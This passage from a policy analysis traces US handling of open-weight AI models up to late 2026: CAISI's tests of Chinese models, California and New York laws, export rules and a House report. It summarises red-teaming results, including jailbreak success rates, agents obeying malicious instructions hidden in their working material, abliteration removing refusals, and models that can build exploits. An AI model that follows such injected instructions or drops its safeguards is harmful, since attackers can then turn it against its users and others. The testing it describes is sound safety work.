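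In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed in the name of national security, but kept the testing. The department told the new centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. "Demonstrable" probably meant that testers could measure the danger, not that harm had already occurred, since nobody had documented a biological or chemical catastrophe involving AI.

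### What CAISI tested

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House asked CAISI to evaluate the AI systems of America's adversaries as well as those of American companies. CAISI's best-known evaluations since then have been of Chinese open-weight models.

| Model | Date of CAISI's results | Were the weights already public? | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Yes | Behind American models in performance, cost and security |
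| Kimi K2 Thinking | Late 2025 | Yes | The most capable Chinese model at its release |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Yes | About eight months behind the frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Yes | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | No | Well below the best models at hacking, but above GLM-5.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | Yes | The open-weight model most capable at hacking |

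The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek covered both the danger that a user will do harm with the model and the separate danger to the user. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on, which could let an outsider take over a user's AI assistant.

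In a statement NIST published with the results, Lutnick drew a conclusion about the second kind, saying that DeepSeek's weakness showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". That is a reason for an American company to choose another model, but not to fear what criminals will do with DeepSeek's weights, since a model that trails its rivals is, other things being equal, less useful to them. NTIA's review had concentrated on misuse, and its marginal risk test is of little use for assessing a model that is bad for the people who adopt it.

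Later evaluations became more informative about misuse. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and found that the model's safeguards depended heavily on how a request was worded. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a public jailbreak. But it never refused any of ten practical tasks that required it to build working attacks on flaws in a browser component. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. CAISI did not check whether the biology answers were correct, so this part of the evaluation measures the model's willingness to answer, not uplift.

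CAISI called its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because anyone with the weights can use "abliteration", a way of editing them to remove the model's tendency to refuse. The centre did not test an abliterated version, so GLM-5.2's score for exploit development, 21% against 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the model as its developer published it. Removing refusals would probably not have changed that score much, since the model was not refusing such tasks, but it could matter much more for biology.

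UK AISI and CAISI published their first results on Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the latest date it had given for publishing the weights. NTIA had wanted this kind of public government test of an open model while the weights were still private. The two institutes ran only a selection of hacking tests because of how the model was hosted.

Kimi K3 was tested on 41 known flaws and never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so on an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company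 systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it access to the network. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks.

The government had a timely public warning, but it had no threshold to compare the result with and no legal power over a Chinese company's decision to publish. The test could still help defenders prepare.

### The conditions one by one

The table compares NTIA's *Recommendations* with what had happened by December 2026. "Unknown" means that no public evidence settles the matter.

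| Condition | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports or audits where the law allows | Dropped | The federal reporting duty ended with the executive order |
| Test leading closed models as an early warning | Partly done | Tests depend on developers' cooperation |
| Set criteria for testing open models before release | Unknown | The government tested Kimi K3 early but published no general criteria |
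| Standardise test methods | Partly done | NIST drafted guidance, and CAISI built and described its own tests |
| Measure the gap between open and closed models | Done | CAISI has estimated it several times |
| Keep a portfolio of risks with indicators and thresholds | Unknown | No agency appears to have published one |
| Hire specialists from several disciplines | Unknown | Published evaluations show technical expertise but little about the rest |
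| Keep the ability to restrict weights | Partly done | Export and procurement powers remain, but the one rule on weights exempted published models |
| Work with other countries | Partly done | Britain and the United States tested models together |

The government did best at the parts that a technical laboratory can do alone. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the frontier from tests of hacking, coding, science, reasoning and mathematics, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026). CAISI also compared GLM-5.2 with closed models that had their outer safeguards switched off. The public cannot use those versions, so the companies must have cooperated. This is the early-warning comparison NTIA had asked for, though it depends on the companies' goodwill.

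The missing thresholds are a more serious failure than the number of "partly done" entries suggests, because the rest of the programme was supposed to feed into them. The stated aims of CAISI's GLM-5.2 report were to assess the model and compare it with earlier ones. The report ranks GLM-5.2 among its rivals but gives no threshold for judging whether a score of 21% on exploit development is tolerable. NTIA had wanted officials to set thresholds before the results came in, when nobody yet had a particular model to defend or attack.

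The government could have classified thresholds, though no public decision has referred to one. Such thresholds would help officials act quickly, but developers would not know what to avoid, and outsiders could not check whether the government had ignored them.

The published evaluations also leave out AI-made sexual abuse material, the harm for which NTIA had the best evidence. They cover large general-purpose language models, not the small image generators used to make this material.

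### California's veto

A month after NTIA reported, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risks. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, including a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

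An amendment had limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. Meta and other supporters of open models still opposed the bill, mainly because it might hold developers responsible for what strangers did with altered versions of their weights. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made an argument closer to the one about missing evidence. She objected that the bill focused on hypothetical existential dangers and neglected demonstrable harms such as deepfakes.

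Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, so he was not relying on the absence of one. He objected instead that the bill judged models by cost and size, and so might miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous. NTIA had made much the same point about thresholds based on size. Newsom also asked for rules that followed the evidence about what AI systems could do.

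Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. In their June 2025 report, they wrote that good policy should take account of "not only observed harms but also prediction and analysis", including simulations and adversarial tests. One of the lead writers, Rishi Bommasani, had also co-written the 2024 paper that set out the marginal risk framework, which suggests that asking for evidence of marginal risk is compatible with acting before harm occurs.

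### Laws that depend on capability

California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025, and New York followed with the RAISE Act. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025.

| Law | Treatment of open weights | What the duties depend on |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No exemption | Computing power used in training, with more duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million |
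| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | No exemption | Computing power and revenue, much as in California |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Free and open-source models escape some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk | Capability, which the law presumes is high above 10²⁵ calculations |

None of the three requires a recorded catastrophe before its main duties begin. All require developers to report certain serious incidents, which can happen only after an incident has occurred. Computing power is only a rough stand-in for capability, as NTIA had warned, but regulators can determine it before anyone has used the model.

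SB 53 also contains a limited marginal risk test. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. Another foundation model cannot serve as the baseline. If a company publishes a model that gives the same dangerous help as an existing open model, the risk still counts under SB 53, but it would not under NTIA's definition. This avoids the problem of a baseline that rises with every model release.

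The revenue threshold fits open-weight developers less well, because a company can give away the weights of a leading model and remain small. CAISI put the 2025 revenue of Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, at $105 million and noted that it had doubled every year since 2022. Even if it doubled again, it would be far below the $500 million at which California's heavier duties start.

### The export rule and the Action Plan

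In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on the spread of AI technology, the first to control exports of model weights. The controls applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since restricting a model achieves little when people can download a more powerful one.

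The bureau judged that the economic and social benefits of open weights "currently" outweighed their risks, a conclusion NTIA had been unwilling to draw six months earlier. It reasoned that open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had trained them with less computing power. Because this argument was about capability, it would have weakened as open models improved. The rule would also have released more closed models from control as that happened.

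In May 2025, two days before companies were due to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, so nobody learned how it would have worked. The administration objected to the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with other countries, not to the rule's treatment of open weights. The rescission removed a control on closed models and left the position of open ones unchanged.

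The Action Plan of July 2025 went further in favour of openness. It said that the decision to publish a model was "fundamentally up to the developer". Meta had asked for this position in 2024, and NTIA had declined to accept it. The plan argued that open models help start-ups, researchers and organisations with sensitive data, and that they have "geostrategic value" because they could become standards around the world. It gave NTIA, which had recommended monitoring open models, the new job of bringing people together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt them.

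Testing continued under the plan, as CAISI's work shows. The plan also called for federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, which would guard against misuse at a later stage. But it did not link test results to a possible restriction on weights.

In these decisions, officials did not argue that open models must be safe because nobody had caused a catastrophe with one. They seldom needed to, because American developers were free to publish unless the government intervened, and the federal government had set no threshold and no deadline for setting one. The lack of a catastrophe probably made that easier to accept, but this is hard to show because the documents give other reasons.

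### Restrictions aimed at China

Members of Congress began asking for limits on Chinese models soon after DeepSeek became famous in early 2025. In April the House Select Committee on China concluded that DeepSeek was a "profound threat" to national security, mainly because it collected Americans' data and sent it to China, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*. The committee suggested barring federal agencies and contractors from buying Chinese AI models.

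The No Adversarial AI Act followed in June 2025 (Baksh and Friedman, *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech*, 2025). According to MeriTalk, it would stop federal agencies from using AI made by companies tied to China and other adversaries unless they got approval. In October 2026, John Moolenaar, a sponsor of the bill and chairman of the House Select Committee on China, was still describing what it would do "if passed" (House Select Committee on China, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026).

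The executive branch moved first, when the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they had. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives the details from the official notice. The order is dated 24 July 2026 but appeared in the Federal Register only on 20 October. It relies on a 2018 law on federal supply chain security and also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek's technology. Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order does not cover national security systems.

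Woollacott (2026) reported in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* that the department's concerns included data protection and the risk of malware. These reasons fit DeepSeek's own app and online service better than its weights, because an agency can run a downloaded model on its own computers without sending DeepSeek anything. The agency may still face risks from hidden behaviour in the model or insecure code it writes, so the wider ban has some logic, but data collection alone would not justify it.

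In July 2026, Engadget relayed a CNBC report that the government also wanted to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI (Cooper, 2026). No general ban had followed by mid-October, when *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) described a mixture of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors. The government had also not put Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, for allegedly copying American models, though GLM's developer was already on it for other reasons. Listing mainly restricts what Americans can export to a company and does not stop anyone from downloading its weights.

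Congress also advanced a bill in September 2026 that would promote the adoption of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill fits the Action Plan, and it shows that since 2024 the developer's country had become more important in Washington than whether the weights were public.

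### The House chairmen's report

Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the Homeland Security Committee, made the fullest case for limits in a report on 20 November 2026. It calls American reliance on Chinese open-weight models a security risk. Their committees had studied Airbnb, the delivery firm DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as examples. The inquiry covered the models' origin, data and training, how companies obtain them, and whether American open models were good enough to compete (House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026)).

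The evidence on adoption is good, because much of it comes from the companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and an assistant that uses them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) also reported that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. These details show that Chinese weights are widely used, but not that they harmed a customer or passed data to China.

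In the foreword to the report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen compare the models with equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue for acting before the technology becomes entrenched because, like the critics of NTIA in 2024, they think waiting makes a mistake harder to undo.

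The chairmen are right that copies of a model are harder to trace than a radio on a mobile phone mast, because companies can adapt and rename them. But the comparison with Huawei is limited, because they also say that replacing a model can take "months of work", while replacing Huawei's equipment took years. A company that finds a problem with Qwen can switch to another model if a good one exists at a similar price, which is presumably why several of the recommendations concern building an American alternative.

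On hacking, the chairmen rely on capability tests and one set of attacks. They cite an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview. The developer is evidently Anthropic, whose researchers published that comparison in September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They also found that simple techniques got round GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it has an interest in this result. CAISI separately found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking, which gives some independent support to the claim about its abilities.

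The foreword then goes a little too far in saying that people can no longer assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. A month earlier, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, had put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch AI's combined measure of hacking ability. The gap between Mythos Preview and the September finding about GLM-5.3 is similar, at five months. But six months may not be a safe lead when the ability in question is building attacks without human help.

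The attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. The foreword cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool made in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacks came closer to serious national harm than the Llama 2 case in NTIA's report, which involved one company, but on the foreword's evidence they do not amount to catastrophic misuse. Their relevance to open weights depends on whether the attacker ran a downloaded copy or used DeepSeek's online service, which the company could have monitored, and on whether another model would have worked as well.

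Some of the committees' other evidence came from classified briefings and closed meetings, which outsiders cannot assess. Members had also watched a closed model, Anthropic's Mythos, find software flaws in a live demonstration the company gave in May, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's (2026) update on the inquiry. The demonstration was the kind of leading indicator that NTIA had in mind, although the audience was a congressional committee and the company chose what to show.

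The chairmen's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and having companies keep a list of the AI components in their products, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The chairmen also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically and start an American open-weight initiative.

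These measures could reduce dependence on China and protect organisations from flaws in the models they use, but they would do little about criminals. Someone who wants to attack a bank can download GLM-5.3 whether or not a federal contractor may use it, and an American open model with the same abilities would be just as useful to that person. The remedies therefore do not match the evidence on misuse. To address misuse, the government would have to look at what a model can do, whoever made it, and decide what to do about dangerous American weights as well.

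### A developer that held back

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that on 14 August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced a two-week delay in publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. No government had required the delay. Vetted security partners examined the model in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were stricter, requiring organisations to register to use their most capable hacking models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Z.ai's announcement within days by warning about open models with such skills.

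Z.ai treated its model's hacking ability as enough reason to wait two weeks. Opponents of restrictions asked the government for stronger evidence in 2024, but a two-week delay is much milder than a ban. The delay was short even for testing. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, almost three weeks after the delay was due to end.
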